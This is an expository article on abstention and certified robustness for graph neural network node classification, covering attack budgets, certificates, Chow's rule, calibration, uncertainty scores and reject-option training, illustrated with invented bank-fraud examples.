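# Abstention and certified predictions in graph node classification

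## Background: node labels, attacks and the option not to answer

Node classification is the task of assigning a class, or label, to every node of a graph when only a few labels are known. In a bank's payment records, for example, accounts are the nodes, a payment links two accounts, and each account has features such as its age and turnover. Investigators have already marked a few accounts as fraudulent or legitimate, and the bank wants labels for the rest. Researchers mostly study the task on citation networks, where the nodes are scientific papers and the label is a paper's topic. The usual tool is a graph neural network (GNN), which computes a node's label from its own features and those of the nodes around it.

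A GNN labels every node, even when there is little evidence for the label or a small manipulation of the graph would change it. Selective classification, also called classification with a reject option, addresses the lack of evidence by letting the system abstain, which means it may withhold a label and leave the node to a person. Robustness certification addresses manipulation with a certificate, which is a proof that no attack up to a stated size changes the prediction for a given node. Shared terms such as "abstain", "accuracy" and "robust" do not always have the same meaning in the two literatures.

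### How a node gets its label

Most GNNs work by message passing. Each node starts with its own features as its representation, and each layer of the network replaces that representation with a function of the node's previous representation and those of its neighbours. Writing N(v) for the neighbours of node v and h for a representation, layer ℓ computes

h_v^(ℓ) = Ψ^(ℓ)( h_v^(ℓ−1), { h_u^(ℓ−1) : u ∈ N(v) } ).

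The last layer outputs one score per class, and the model assigns the node the class with the highest score. In the graph convolutional network (GCN), a standard design, Ψ takes a weighted average over the node and its neighbours, multiplies the result by a trained matrix and applies a simple non-linear function.

One layer carries information across one link, so after k layers a prediction depends on features up to k links away. The nodes within that distance form the receptive field. In *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, Zügner and Günnemann (2019) simplified the analysis of each node by keeping only its receptive field. Some GNNs have no such distance limit. In *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019) studied a model that spreads class scores along random walks of any length, so a few changed edges can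 affect the predictions for all nodes.

Averaging over neighbours helps because linked nodes tend to share a label, a property called homophily. For example, papers mostly cite papers on the same topic. Payment networks may show less homophily, since a fraudster can deal mainly with honest customers.

In a toy network, five accounts are linked in a line, 1–2–3–4–5. Each account has one feature, which is 1 if the account forwards money within minutes of receiving it and 0 otherwise. Accounts 1 and 2 have a 1 and the others have a 0. A one-layer classifier averages each account's feature with those of its neighbours and labels the account "fraudulent" if the average exceeds one half and "legitimate" otherwise. The averages for accounts 1 to 5 are 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 and 0, so the classifier labels accounts 1 and 2 "fraudulent" and the rest "legitimate".

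Now the owner of account 1 slows down the transfers, and that account's feature becomes 0. The average for account 2 falls from 2/3 to 1/3 and its label becomes "legitimate", although account 2 has behaved exactly as before. Account 1 also becomes "legitimate", with an average of exactly one half. The change does not affect accounts 3, 4 and 5. A second round of averaging would carry it one link further, and the score of account 3 would fall from 1/3 to 2/9. The owner of account 2 could get the same result without the other owner's help by sending one payment to account 4. The new link would add another 0 and lower the average to 2/4.

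### What an attacker may change, and when

A threat model specifies what the attacker may change and when. The attack budget is the largest number of changes the attacker is assumed to make. For changes to binary features, Zügner and Günnemann set a global budget of Q changed entries in the whole receptive field and a local budget of q per node. Bojchevski and Günnemann do the same for edges, and also let the defender divide the edges into fixed ones and fragile ones, which the attacker can add or remove. A set F of fragile edges gives 2^|F| possible graphs before the budgets rule any out, so checking every graph quickly becomes infeasible as F grows.

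Adding and deleting links are rarely equally easy. In a payment network, for example, anyone can add a link by sending a payment, but deleting one means erasing it from the bank's records. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, therefore use separate budgets for additions and deletions. They found edge additions the hardest case to certify. They attribute this to the small number of links most nodes have (about six on average in Cora-ML, a citation benchmark), which means a handful of new links to nodes of another class can outweigh the old ones. Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing*, consider a stronger attacker who controls a few whole nodes and can rewrite all of their features.

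An attack budget of one means different things in different papers. It may let the attacker change one bit in one account's record or the entire contents of a hijacked account. Replacing one link with another usually counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion. A guarantee against changed features does not cover changed links unless the threat model includes both.

The two kinds of attack differ in timing. In evasion, the attacker alters the graph on which an already trained model makes predictions. In poisoning, the attacker alters the training data, for instance by getting investigators to mark the wrong accounts. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, give the attacker separate budgets for flipping training labels and changing edges, and describe certification against poisoning as largely underexplored.

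The test setting also affects how much evasion results mean. In the transductive setting, the whole graph is present during training, including the nodes to be labelled, as when a bank classifies its existing accounts. In the inductive setting, new nodes arrive later, as when customers open new accounts. A defender in the transductive setting sees the clean graph before an evasion attack and could simply store the predictions. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) proves that a classifier that memorises its predictions on the clean graph and ignores every later change has perfect robustness without losing accuracy. Scholten and colleagues describe a practical version, which fits a plain neural network without message passing to the labels that a GNN produced during training. For that reason, they ran their main tests inductively. *EvA* (2025), a study of attacks on graphs,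 likewise argues that transductive tests give a false sense of robustness. High certified percentages from transductive evasion tests are therefore weaker evidence of robustness than they appear. This objection does not apply to poisoning, where the attacker changes the data before the defender has a clean copy to memorise.

### What a certificate proves

Let B_r(G) be the set of all graphs that an attacker with budget r can make from the graph G. The prediction f_v(G) for node v has a certificate at radius r if

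f_v(G′) = f_v(G) for every G′ in B_r(G).

The node's certified radius is the largest r for which the certificate holds. One way to certify the node at a given r is to compute the worst-case margin, which is the predicted class's smallest lead over any other class across all graphs in B_r(G). If this margin is positive, no permitted attack changes the label.

The bank's graph may already have been attacked. Bojchevski and colleagues point out that the definition still helps, because if the unseen clean graph is within the budget of the observed graph, the certificate guarantees the same prediction on both.

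The check can be done by hand for the five accounts, because a budget of one changed feature allows only five attacks. Accounts 1, 2 and 3 each change label under at least one of them. Account 4's label changes only after two features change, since a single 1 among three features gives an average of 1/3. Account 5 also needs two changes. The table adds true labels, which are invented so that account 5 belongs to a careful fraudster.

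| Account | Average | Predicted label | True label | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | fraudulent | fraudulent | 0 |
| 2 | 2/3 | fraudulent | fraudulent | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | legitimate | legitimate | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | legitimate | legitimate | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | legitimate | fraudulent | 1 |

Accounts 1, 2 and 3 have correct labels but no certificate at radius 1. Account 5 has a wrong label and a valid certificate, which guarantees that the label will stay wrong after any single change to the data.

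Two measures distinguish these cases. The certified ratio at radius r is the share of all nodes whose prediction has a certificate at that radius, whether or not the prediction is correct. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of all nodes whose prediction is correct and has a certificate at that radius. At radius 1, the certified ratio here is 2/5 (40%) and certified accuracy is 1/5 (20%). Ordinary accuracy on the same accounts is 80%.

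The certified ratio is easy to inflate. A classifier that outputs "legitimate" for every account has a certified ratio of 100% at any radius, even though it never flags an account. Certified accuracy reduces this problem, but it also needs a baseline. A network that uses only each node's own features ignores links, so no attack on links can change its output. Gosch and colleagues therefore treat any certified accuracy against link changes as trivial if it is below that of such a network. In the toy example, labelling each account by its own feature alone produces the same five labels, so the baseline is very strong.

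Checking every attack, as in the toy example, is an exact method because it always determines whether a successful attack exists. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, contrast exact methods with conservative ones, which either prove that no successful attack exists or give no certificate, sometimes even when the prediction is safe. Most methods that scale to real networks are conservative, so a missing certificate is weak evidence of danger. The node may be vulnerable, or the bound may be too loose to prove it safe.

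### The option not to answer

The standard formal account of abstention predates GNNs. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, define a selective classifier as a pair (f, g). The classifier f assigns labels as usual. The selector g outputs 1 or 0 for each input x: if g(x) = 1 the system answers with f(x), and if g(x) = 0 it abstains. Two quantities describe how well the pair does. Coverage is the share of inputs that receive an answer, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers:

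φ(f, g) = E[ g(x) ]

R(f, g) = E[ ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x) ] / φ(f, g)

Here y is the true label, ℓ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and E is the average over the distribution that the inputs come from. On a finite set of test nodes both reduce to counting. Coverage is the number of answered nodes divided by the number of nodes, and selective risk is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of answers. (The nodes of one graph are not independent draws from a distribution. That does no harm to the counting, but it matters a good deal for promises about nodes outside the test set.)

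Most selectors compare a confidence score with a threshold, and raising the threshold lowers coverage. Plotting selective risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. Suppose the bank ranks ten accounts by how confident the classifier is in its predictions, from most to least, and the classifier is wrong about the 4th, 8th and 10th.

| Accounts answered | Coverage | Wrong answers | Selective risk |
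|---|---|---|---|
| all 10 | 100% | 3 | 30% |
| top 8 | 80% | 2 | 25% |
| top 7 | 70% | 1 | 14% |
| top 5 | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| top 3 | 30% | 0 | 0% |

Selective risk rises when coverage drops from 70% to 50%, because the two extra accounts withheld both had correct labels and the confident error ranked 4th was kept. Abstaining more often lowers the error rate only if the score ranks errors below correct answers.

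In measurements on graphs, error generally falls as coverage falls. In *Node Classification With Integrated Reject Option*, Bhaskar, Gayen and colleagues (2024) trained a GNN with a built-in selector. On the Cora citation network, its accuracy on answered nodes rose from 81.65% at full coverage to 93.96% at a target coverage of 50%. On the PubMed citation network, accuracy was slightly lower at 70% coverage (79.8%) than at 80% (80.9%), but the difference was smaller than the variation between training runs.

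A bank can choose its point on the curve by fixing an acceptable coverage or by assigning a cost to abstention. With the second method, each wrong answer costs 1 and each abstention costs d, with d below 1. For the ten accounts, the average cost is lowest when the bank answers only the top three if d is 0.2 (0.14 per account), and the top seven if d is 0.4 (0.22). Geifman and El-Yaniv preferred risk and coverage because in many applications nobody can set sensible costs. *AbstainGNN* (2026), which concerns labels for whole graphs, also divides the field into cost-based and coverage-based approaches, and cites only a couple of earlier works on graphs.

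A certificate can also serve as the selector, so that the classifier answers for a node if its prediction is certified at the required radius and abstains otherwise. Coverage then equals the certified ratio, and selective risk on the unattacked graph equals 1 − (certified accuracy / certified ratio). For the five accounts, that is 1 − 0.2/0.4, or 50%, whereas answering for all five gives an error rate of 20%. The example is contrived, and in real data stable predictions may well be correct more often than unstable ones. But the definition of a certificate doesn't imply this, so it has to be measured.

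### Three reasons to withhold a label

A system that uses both confidence scores and certificates can end up without a label for a node in three ways.

The model may be uncertain, meaning that its confidence score on the graph as it stands falls below the threshold. The sampled vote may be undecided. This reason arises only with a smoothed classifier, which labels a node by majority vote over many randomly altered copies of the graph. From a finite sample of copies one can only bound each class's true share of the vote, and the classifier of Scholten and colleagues abstains if the lower bound for the leading class does not exceed the upper bound for the runner-up. Finally, there may be no certificate at the required budget. In their method a certificate requires the leading class to stay ahead even after the attacker has moved as much of the vote as the budget allows. If that amount is Δ,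 the condition is

(lower bound for the leader) − Δ > (upper bound for the runner-up) + Δ.

The invented accounts P, Q and R below show how the three differ. The confidence threshold is 0.8, the vote uses 3,000 copies, and an attacker with the required budget can move at most 25 percentage points of the vote (Δ = 0.25).

| Account | Confidence | Leader's share, at least | Runner-up's share, at most | Confident enough? | Vote decided? | Certificate? |
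|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.03 | no | yes | yes |
| Q | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.51 | yes | no | no |
| R | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.32 | yes | yes | no |

Account P fails only on confidence. Each copy counts as one full vote for its top class, however narrow the lead, so a model that favours "fraudulent" by 0.55 to 0.45 on nearly every copy produces an almost unanimous vote. Account R fails only on the certificate. Its vote has a clear winner, but 0.68 − 0.25 is less than 0.32 + 0.25.

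The model is confident about account Q, but the vote is split. This can happen when the label depends on one link that the random alterations remove about half the time. Q also lacks a certificate, because bounds that overlap before the attacker changes anything cannot satisfy the stricter condition afterwards. So when the certificate is computed from the vote, any node that fails on the vote also lacks a certificate.

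A node can have an evenly split vote and still be certified if the certificate comes from another method. Account 4 in the line of five has the most extreme score possible and a certificate by enumeration at radius 1. Suppose that each random copy flips every feature with probability one half. The account's three relevant features then become coin tosses, and the vote splits evenly. The case is contrived, because noise that heavy would make any smoothed classifier useless. The certificate also applies to the original averaging rule, which is a different classifier from the vote, so anyone combining the two kinds of evidence needs to be clear about which classifier issues the label.

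The distinction matters because the remedies differ. More samples can settle an undecided vote. If the true split for Q is 51 to 49, 100,000 copies would normally be enough to separate the bounds, and the vote would then give Q a label but still no certificate. More samples do little for R, whose problem is the size of Δ, and nothing for P, which needs better evidence about the account itself.

Account 5 passes all three tests, but its label is wrong. Its score is as far from the threshold as possible, it has a certificate at radius 1, and the vote for its label is about 99 to 1 when features in each copy are flipped with probability 0.1. Measuring how common such cases are would require a comparison with accounts whose true labels investigators have established.

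## Abstaining on uncertain nodes

To abstain on uncertain nodes, the system first computes a confidence score for every node. It then chooses a threshold using held-out nodes, which have known labels but were not used in training. Finally, it labels the nodes whose scores reach the threshold and abstains on the rest.

The usual score is softmax confidence. The softmax function turns the network's K class scores, z_1 to z_K, into probabilities that add up to 1:

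p_k = exp(z_k) / ( exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K) ).

The largest p_k is the node's confidence. For example, class scores of 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, so the confidence is 0.88.

To set the threshold for 80% coverage, the bank sorts the held-out accounts by confidence and picks the value that 80% of them meet or exceed. Coverage on new accounts will differ a little. With 500 held-out accounts, the typical difference is about two percentage points if accounts are independent, and it may be larger if they are linked. If the bank starts from a cost instead, it can calculate the threshold with Chow's rule.

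### Chow's rule

As before, a wrong answer costs 1 and abstaining costs d, which for a bank is mainly an investigator's time. Let p_k be the true probability that the node belongs to class k, given everything the system can observe. Answering "class k" then costs 1 − p_k on average. The cheapest answer is the most probable class, at a cost of 1 − p_max. Abstaining is cheaper when d < 1 − p_max, so the system should abstain when

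p_max < 1 − d.

*Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (Franc and Paplham, 2025) gives the general rule that, for any measure of loss, a model should abstain when the expected loss of its best answer exceeds the penalty for abstaining.

With d = 0.2, the threshold is 0.8. Suppose four accounts have most probable labels with probabilities of 0.95, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.55. Answering for all four gives an expected loss of 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.30 + 0.45 = 0.95, and abstaining on all four gives a loss of 0.80. Under Chow's rule, the classifier answers for the first two and abstains on the others, which gives an expected loss of 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.60.

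The rule also sets an upper limit on useful values of d. With K classes, the most probable class has a probability of at least 1/K, so abstaining never reduces the expected loss if d is (K − 1)/K or more. For two classes the limit is 0.5, which is the expected loss of a random guess.

Chow's rule requires the true class probabilities, but a GNN only estimates them. If a network assigns a probability of 0.85 to its predictions for a group of accounts but gets only 70% of them right, the rule accepts predictions with an average loss of 0.30 when abstaining would have a loss of 0.20. If the network assigns 0.70 to predictions that are right 90% of the time, the rule abstains at a loss of 0.20 when answering would have an average loss of 0.10. A threshold set by target coverage is less sensitive to such errors because it uses only the order of the scores.

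### How neighbours affect confidence

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, it should be right on 80% of the nodes where its confidence is 0.8. The standard measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, researchers sort test nodes into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of nodes in its bin.

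Image classifiers tend to be over-confident, while GNNs are more often under-confident, according to earlier work summarised in *Interpretable structural temperature scaling for calibrating graph neural networks and point-cloud segmentation* (Huang, 2026). The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which divides all class scores by one positive number T before the softmax. A T below 1 raises confidence, and a T above 1 lowers it. The predicted labels stay the same because the division does not change which score is highest. The best T is estimated from the held-out nodes.

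One temperature for the whole graph assumes that every node needs the same correction. Tae, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *HoTS*, show why this fails when neighbourhoods differ. They analyse a random-graph model in which each node's features scatter around the mean of its class, every node has m neighbours, and a one-layer network averages each node with those neighbours. Let h be the share of a node's neighbours that belong to its own class, and rescale it as h̃ = (Kh − 1)/(K − 1), so that 0 means neighbours of random classes and 1 means that all of them match. The correct temperature is then

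T = σ² / ( ρ (1 + m·h̃) ),

where σ² is the noise in the features and ρ is the distance of each class mean from the overall centre. Matching neighbours supply extra evidence for the node's class, so the same class scores deserve more confidence.

The number of matching neighbours can change the probability a lot, even among accounts with identical class scores. Suppose there are two classes and each account has four neighbours. If the leading class has a probability of 62% when two neighbours match, the formula gives 82% when three match and 92% when all four do. When only one matches, the probability falls to 38%, so the other class becomes more likely. No positive temperature can produce that reversal. A fraudster who deals mainly with honest customers would be in this last group.

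Nobody knows h for an unlabelled node, so Tae and colleagues train a small second GNN to estimate it. Their calibrator then sets the temperature of node v to

T_v = T_0 + β·s_v / ( |h̃_v| + ε )^α.

Here s_v is larger when the probabilities concentrate on few classes, ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and the held-out nodes determine T_0, β and α. Across 18 datasets and two types of GNN, average ECE was 11.43% without calibration, 6.04% with a single temperature and 4.79% with HoTS. On Cora, a single temperature already cut ECE from 19.64% to 3.14%, and HoTS reached 2.50%. On three small networks of university web pages with little homophily, HoTS had the lowest ECE of all the methods, but its ECE was still 14% to 15%, so a threshold of 0.8 from Chow's rule is hard to trust there.

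These corrections had much less effect on which nodes a system should answer. Tae and colleagues ranked nodes by confidence and kept the top 70%. Average accuracy on those nodes was 73.60% before calibration, 73.73% with a single temperature and 73.81% with HoTS, compared with 67.39% at full coverage. Calibration more than halved the calibration error but raised accuracy on the answered nodes by at most 0.21 percentage points. A single temperature cannot change the ranking when there are only two classes, but it can reorder some nodes when there are more, because confidence then also depends on how the remaining probability is divided. Calibration therefore matters little to a bank that fixes its coverage in advance, but it determines how many accounts the system answers if the bank applies Chow's rule.

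The benefit of graph structure for calibration is less settled than early work suggested. In the tests of *What Makes Graph Neural Networks Miscalibrated?* (2022), the best result always came from a method that used the graph to adjust each node separately. In the newer comparison by Tae and colleagues, methods that ignore the graph had the lowest ECE on nine of the 18 datasets. Huang compared twelve calibrators on seven graphs. His own method, a linear formula with twelve parameters, lowered the negative log-likelihood on test nodes by only 1.8% relative to a single temperature.

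Nodes far from any labelled node can be more over-confident than the average suggests. In two networks of Amazon products, Huang found that nodes three or more links from any labelled node remained 16 to 27 percentage points over-confident after temperature scaling. A selector would answer for many of these nodes when it should abstain. Huang's method, which accounts for distance to labelled nodes, reduced the over-confidence to between 8 and 18 points.

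Such per-node corrections need enough held-out labels. With about 14 calibration nodes on Cora, and similarly small shares on two other citation networks, Huang's method had an average loss of 0.827, compared with 0.643 for a single temperature. The two methods performed equally well when he kept half of the usual calibration nodes. He recommends a simple global method when there are fewer than about 100 calibration nodes. A bank that can set aside only 60 investigated accounts for calibration would do better with a single temperature, even though its most isolated accounts may then look safer than they are.

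### Noisy evidence and missing evidence

A softmax confidence of 0.55 can have two causes, which the score alone cannot distinguish. The bank may have investigated many similar accounts and found that 55% were fraudulent, so the features cannot separate the two classes. This uncertainty is aleatoric, and more labels of the same kind will not reduce it. Or the bank may have seen hardly any similar accounts, in which case the uncertainty is epistemic and more labels would help.

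Franc and Paplham propose a rule that abstains only on epistemic uncertainty. It uses the expected regret, which is the average extra loss from using the trained predictor rather than an ideal one that knows the true distribution of the data. If x is the input, D the training data and θ the unknown true parameters, the regret is

E(x, D) = average of [ loss of the trained predictor − loss of the ideal predictor that knows θ ],

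with the average over the values of θ that remain plausible after training and the labels they imply. The system abstains when E exceeds a cost δ.

Suppose two models of fraud fit the bank's data equally well. For account X, the first model gives a 95% chance of fraud and the second gives 15%. For account Y, both give 55%. The average is 55% in each case, so "fraudulent" is the best answer for both accounts and is wrong 45% of the time. Someone who knew which model was true would be wrong about X only 10% of the time on average (5% under the first model and 15% under the second), so the regret is 0.35. They would still be wrong about Y 45% of the time, so the regret is zero. With d = δ = 0.2, Chow's rule abstains on both accounts, while the regret rule abstains only on X.

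Answering for Y means accepting an error rate of 45%. The regret rule is therefore a poor choice for a bank that wants few errors among its answers, but it is useful for finding the accounts where more training labels would improve the predictions. Franc and Paplham illustrate the rule by fitting a straight line to ten data points. Their theory assumes that training examples are independent, but the nodes of a graph are not.

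The best-known method for separating the two kinds of uncertainty on graphs is the Graph Posterior Network, which Stadler and colleagues presented in 2021. It first uses each node's own features to estimate how much training data of each class resembles the node, and expresses this as a count of imaginary observations for each class. It then spreads the counts along the links, so that neighbours with high counts also add evidence. Adding 1 to each count gives the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how uncertain the class probabilities themselves are.

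For example, counts of 54 and 44 give a fraud probability of 55/100, or 0.55. Counts of 0.2 and 0 also give about 0.55 (1.2/2.2), but from almost no evidence. The expected regret is about 0.01 for the first account and 0.20 for the second, so with a δ of 0.1 the classifier would abstain only on the second.

Energy-based scores measure something similar without a specially built network. The energy of a node is

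−log( exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K) ),

and a high energy is taken as a sign of an unfamiliar node. Class scores of 6 and 5 give the same softmax confidence as scores of 1 and 0, namely 0.73, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Their energies are −6.31 and −1.31. In 2024 Fuchsgruber, Wollschläger and Günnemann proposed a version for graphs that combines energies from different scales of the graph. The interpretation of energy rests on the observation that networks tend to give familiar inputs larger scores, and nothing in ordinary training ensures this.

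The scores therefore withhold different nodes, and each has its own blind spot:

| Score | Nodes it withholds first | Nodes it may wrongly answer |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | nodes between two classes | over-confident nodes far from any label |
| Confidence recalibrated per node | nodes between classes, or with little support from neighbours | nodes unlike those used for calibration |
| Amount of evidence, or energy | nodes unlike the training data | familiar nodes whose class the features cannot settle |
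| Expected regret | nodes on which plausible models disagree | nodes on which all plausible models are equally unsure |

### Training a network to abstain

All of these scores come from a network trained to label every node. *Node Classification With Reject Option* (Kuchipudi, Gayen and colleagues, 2025) instead accounts for abstention when training a GNN. It is the published version of the preprint by Bhaskar and colleagues. Its two models, NCwR-Cov and NCwR-Cost, both use a graph attention network, a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour.

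NCwR-Cov aims at a target coverage c. Besides the usual prediction head, which outputs class probabilities, it has a selection head that outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each node. Training minimises

r(f, g) + λ · max(0, c − φ(g))²,

where r(f, g) is the selective risk on the training nodes, φ(g) is their coverage and λ is 32. (The risk here uses cross-entropy, a smooth substitute for counting errors.) The second term is a penalty for answering too few nodes. With a target of 70% and an actual coverage of 60%, it adds 32 × 0.1² = 0.32, whereas coverage above the target adds nothing. Without this penalty, the network could lower its risk by answering only a handful of easy nodes.

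The prediction head learns little from nodes that the selector leaves out, so an auxiliary head classifies every training node, and its loss counts for half of the total. The system uses this head only during training. Since coverage on new nodes usually differs from the target, Kuchipudi and colleagues then reset the selection threshold using the validation nodes.

NCwR-Cost starts from the cost d. It treats "reject" as an extra class, number K + 1, and abstains when that class has the highest output. No training node carries the label "reject", so the loss rewards the extra output directly:

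loss = −log f_y − (1 − d) · log f_{K+1}.

Here f_y is the output for the true class. A smaller d gives more weight to the reject output, and at d = 1 the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy.

This loss leads back to Chow's rule. If the true class probabilities of a node are p_1, …, p_K, the average loss is lowest when

f_k = p_k / (2 − d) and f_{K+1} = (1 − d) / (2 − d).

The reject output is largest exactly when 1 − d is greater than every p_k. For probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and d = 0.4, the class outputs are 0.31, 0.19 and 0.13 and the reject output is 0.38, so the model abstains. At d = 0.6, the reject output falls to 0.29 and the first class output rises to 0.36, so the model predicts the first class. A perfectly trained NCwR-Cost would make the same decisions as Chow's rule with true probabilities. How closely a real network matches these decisions depends on its training data.

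Kuchipudi and colleagues tested both models on four citation networks and averaged ten training runs. On Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed they trained with only 20 labelled nodes per class, used 500 nodes for validation and tested on 1,000. On ogbn-arxiv, a much larger network, they used the standard division of the data. The accuracy of NCwR-Cov on answered nodes was as follows:

| Target coverage | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed | ogbn-arxiv |
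|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 81.65% | 70.12% | 76.70% | 69.28% |
| 90% | 86.65% | 72.00% | 79.70% | 72.10% |
| 80% | 89.12% | 72.80% | 80.90% | 73.12% |
| 70% | 91.29% | 75.90% | 79.80% | 75.21% |
| 60% | 92.65% | 79.60% | 82.60% | 77.92% |
| 50% | 93.96% | 81.30% | 83.20% | 79.46% |

On Cora, the full-coverage model mislabels about 184 of the 1,000 test papers, and the model at 50% coverage mislabels about 30 of the 500 it labels. If the models make similar mistakes, the full-coverage model mislabels about 153 of the 500 withheld papers and labels the other 347 correctly. Its error rate would then be roughly 31% on the withheld papers, compared with 18% overall.

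The same calculation for PubMed gives an error rate of about 30% among withheld nodes, compared with 23% overall, so the selector is only moderately better than withholding nodes at random. Results on PubMed also vary more between runs, with a standard deviation of 3.34 percentage points at 50% coverage, about half the total gain from abstaining.

Results for NCwR-Cost reveal a different problem. The table gives the average cost per node, with 1 for an error and d for an abstention, as Bhaskar and colleagues reported it:

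| d | Cora: coverage | Cora: accuracy | Cora: cost | CiteSeer: coverage | CiteSeer: accuracy | CiteSeer: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42.6% | 95.8% | 0.305 | 9.7% | 91.6% | 0.460 |
| 0.6 | 53.1% | 95.0% | 0.308 | 17.6% | 87.9% | 0.516 |
| 0.7 | 66.3% | 92.8% | 0.283 | 33.5% | 85.5% | 0.514 |
| 0.8 | 83.3% | 90.1% | 0.216 | 57.1% | 79.5% | 0.460 |
| 0.85 | 90.5% | 87.2% | 0.196 | 79.2% | 75.8% | 0.368 |
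| no abstention | 100% | 81.65% | 0.178 | 100% | 70.12% | 0.299 |

Accuracy on the answered nodes is high, but the model has a higher cost than a GNN that answers for all nodes at every value of d. The pattern is the same on PubMed, where the model's costs are 0.309 and 0.298, compared with 0.233 for the GNN. On ogbn-arxiv, the published costs do not match the published accuracy and coverage. The cost recalculated from accuracy and coverage is 0.374 at d = 0.5, compared with 0.307 without abstention. At d = 0.8, the two costs are about equal.

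The reason is that NCwR-Cost abstains far too often. At d = 0.5, Chow's rule abstains on a node only if its best label is more likely to be wrong than right. NCwR-Cost abstained on 57% of the Cora nodes, and an ordinary GNN would have labelled about 71% of those correctly. CiteSeer has six classes, so Chow's rule never abstains once d exceeds 5/6, or about 0.83. At d = 0.85, NCwR-Cost still abstained on a fifth of the nodes. With 20 labelled examples per class, the reject output evidently estimates the threshold poorly.

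NCwR-Cost's ranking of nodes is better than its threshold. At equal coverage, NCwR-Cost was more accurate than a plain softmax threshold on all the citation networks in Kuchipudi and colleagues' comparison. NCwR-Cov also beat the softmax threshold, except at 60% coverage on PubMed. Another baseline, which computed a prediction set for each node and abstained if the set held more than one label, was marginally better than NCwR-Cov at coverages below 60%. A bank could therefore use NCwR-Cost's ranking and choose the threshold on held-out accounts, instead of using the one that training produces.

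Kuchipudi and colleagues conclude that the cost-based model is better than the coverage-based one because a coverage target does not force the network to reject the hardest nodes. Their plots for Cora fit this explanation. Both models mostly rejected nodes where classes overlap, but at about 50% coverage NCwR-Cov rejected disproportionately many nodes from two of the classes. In a payment network, such a model could meet its overall coverage target while abstaining on most of the fraudulent accounts.

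In their legal test, however, NCwR-Cov did better than NCwR-Cost. The task was to predict whether the Supreme Court of India accepted a petition, using a network of its cases linked by citations. About 7,600 cases had labels, and another 24,900 or so unlabeled cases added links. NCwR-Cov reached 90.58% accuracy at a target coverage of 70% and 97.55% at 50%. NCwR-Cost reached 87.24% at 67% coverage and about 80% when it answered nearly every case. NCwR-Cov was also more accurate at similar coverage on two medical datasets that the team had converted into graphs. NCwR-Cost's advantage may therefore be specific to the citation benchmarks.

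*AbstainGNN* (2026) takes a third approach, although it labels whole graphs, such as molecules, rather than single nodes. A separate GNN learns to predict whether the classifier's label is correct. Training begins with the classifier alone. In the second stage, the abstention network learns from the classifier's correct and incorrect predictions, and an added penalty pulls graphs of the same class closer together in the network's internal representation. Removing either the first stage or the penalty raised the error rate at a given coverage, so the gains do not come from the extra network alone.

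AbstainGNN had the lowest or nearly the lowest error rate at every coverage tested on five datasets, with average relative reductions of 4.8% to 16.8%. The largest reduction was on a dataset of 188 molecules, with about 38 used for testing, so one or two molecules can produce that reduction. In the same tests, a plain softmax threshold had a better average rank than NCwR-Cost on four of the five datasets. NCwR-Cost was built for nodes and may transfer badly to whole graphs, but the result suggests that training a network to abstain does not reliably improve on a simple threshold.

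### Why a score does not protect against an attacker

Every score in this section depends on the graph, so an attacker who changes the graph can change the score along with the label. In the line of five accounts, the toy classifier labels account 2 "fraudulent" because its average, 2/3, is above the threshold of 1/2. The distance from the threshold, here 1/6, can serve as a confidence score. If the owners of accounts 1 and 2 both slow down their transfers, the average falls to 0, the label changes to "legitimate", and the distance grows to 1/2, the largest possible value. A selector that abstained on account 2 before the attack would now return the wrong label.

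Scores based on evidence have a similar weakness. The Graph Posterior Network spreads evidence along links, so a fraudster can gain evidence by paying well-documented honest accounts. An attacker can also lower scores so that the system abstains on nodes it would have labeled correctly.

Calibration does not protect against an attacker, because it describes averages over nodes like those in the held-out set. At a confidence of 0.95, about 95 of 100 such nodes are classified correctly, and an attacker can look for the other five or create new errors. Tae and colleagues examined changes to randomly chosen edges, but an attacker picks the most damaging ones. An attacker who can also alter the labels of held-out nodes can manipulate the threshold.

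Chow's rule, the calibrators, the uncertainty estimates and the trained selectors all evaluate only the input graph. A guarantee would need a bound on the label, or on the score used to decide whether to abstain, over every graph in B_r(G).

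## Guaranteeing the error rate among answered nodes

A threshold that gives a 5% error rate on held-out accounts may give a higher rate on other accounts. The held-out sample may have been easier to classify by chance, and the bank may have picked the threshold because it did well on that sample. Two methods use held-out labels to provide a statistical guarantee. Selection with guaranteed risk puts an upper bound on the error rate among answered nodes. Conformal prediction gives each node a set of labels that contains the true one with a stated probability, and the system can then abstain unless the set has exactly one label.

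### Selection with guaranteed risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm takes a trained classifier, any confidence score, a target selective risk r* and a small failure probability δ. It returns a confidence threshold and an upper bound on the selective risk. The true selective risk exceeds this bound with probability less than δ.

The bound comes from the binomial distribution. Suppose the classifier answers for n held-out nodes and gets k of them wrong. The bound b is the error rate that solves

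Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) · b^j · (1 − b)^(n−j) = δ.

The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer errors if the true error rate is b. If the true rate were above b, this probability would be even lower.

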